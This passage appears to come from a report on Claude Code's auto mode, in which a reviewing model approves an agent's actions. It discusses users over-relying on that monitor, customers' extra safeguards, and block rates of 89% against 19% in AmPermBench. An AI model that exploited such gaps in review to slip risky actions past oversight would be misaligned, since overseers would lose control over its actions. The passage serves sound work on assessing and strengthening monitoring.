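People can also rely too much on a safeguard they never see. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan, which means many users never chose it. They may not know that edits to project files skip the review.

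*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, says employees no longer have to "monitor their agents for hours on end". An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed.

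These customers use other safeguards alongside the reviewing model. Nuro's engineers prohibit the most dangerous commands outright, and the manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Users who accept the default may have none of these protections.

Under the earlier formula for risky delegation, people would have to delegate about nine times as much risky work to cancel the benefit of the 89% block rate in Anthropic's experiment. At the 19% that auto mode caught in AmPermBench, less than a quarter more would be enough. Users can't easily tell which figure is closer to their own work. Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions, but users can't see from it what the review let through.
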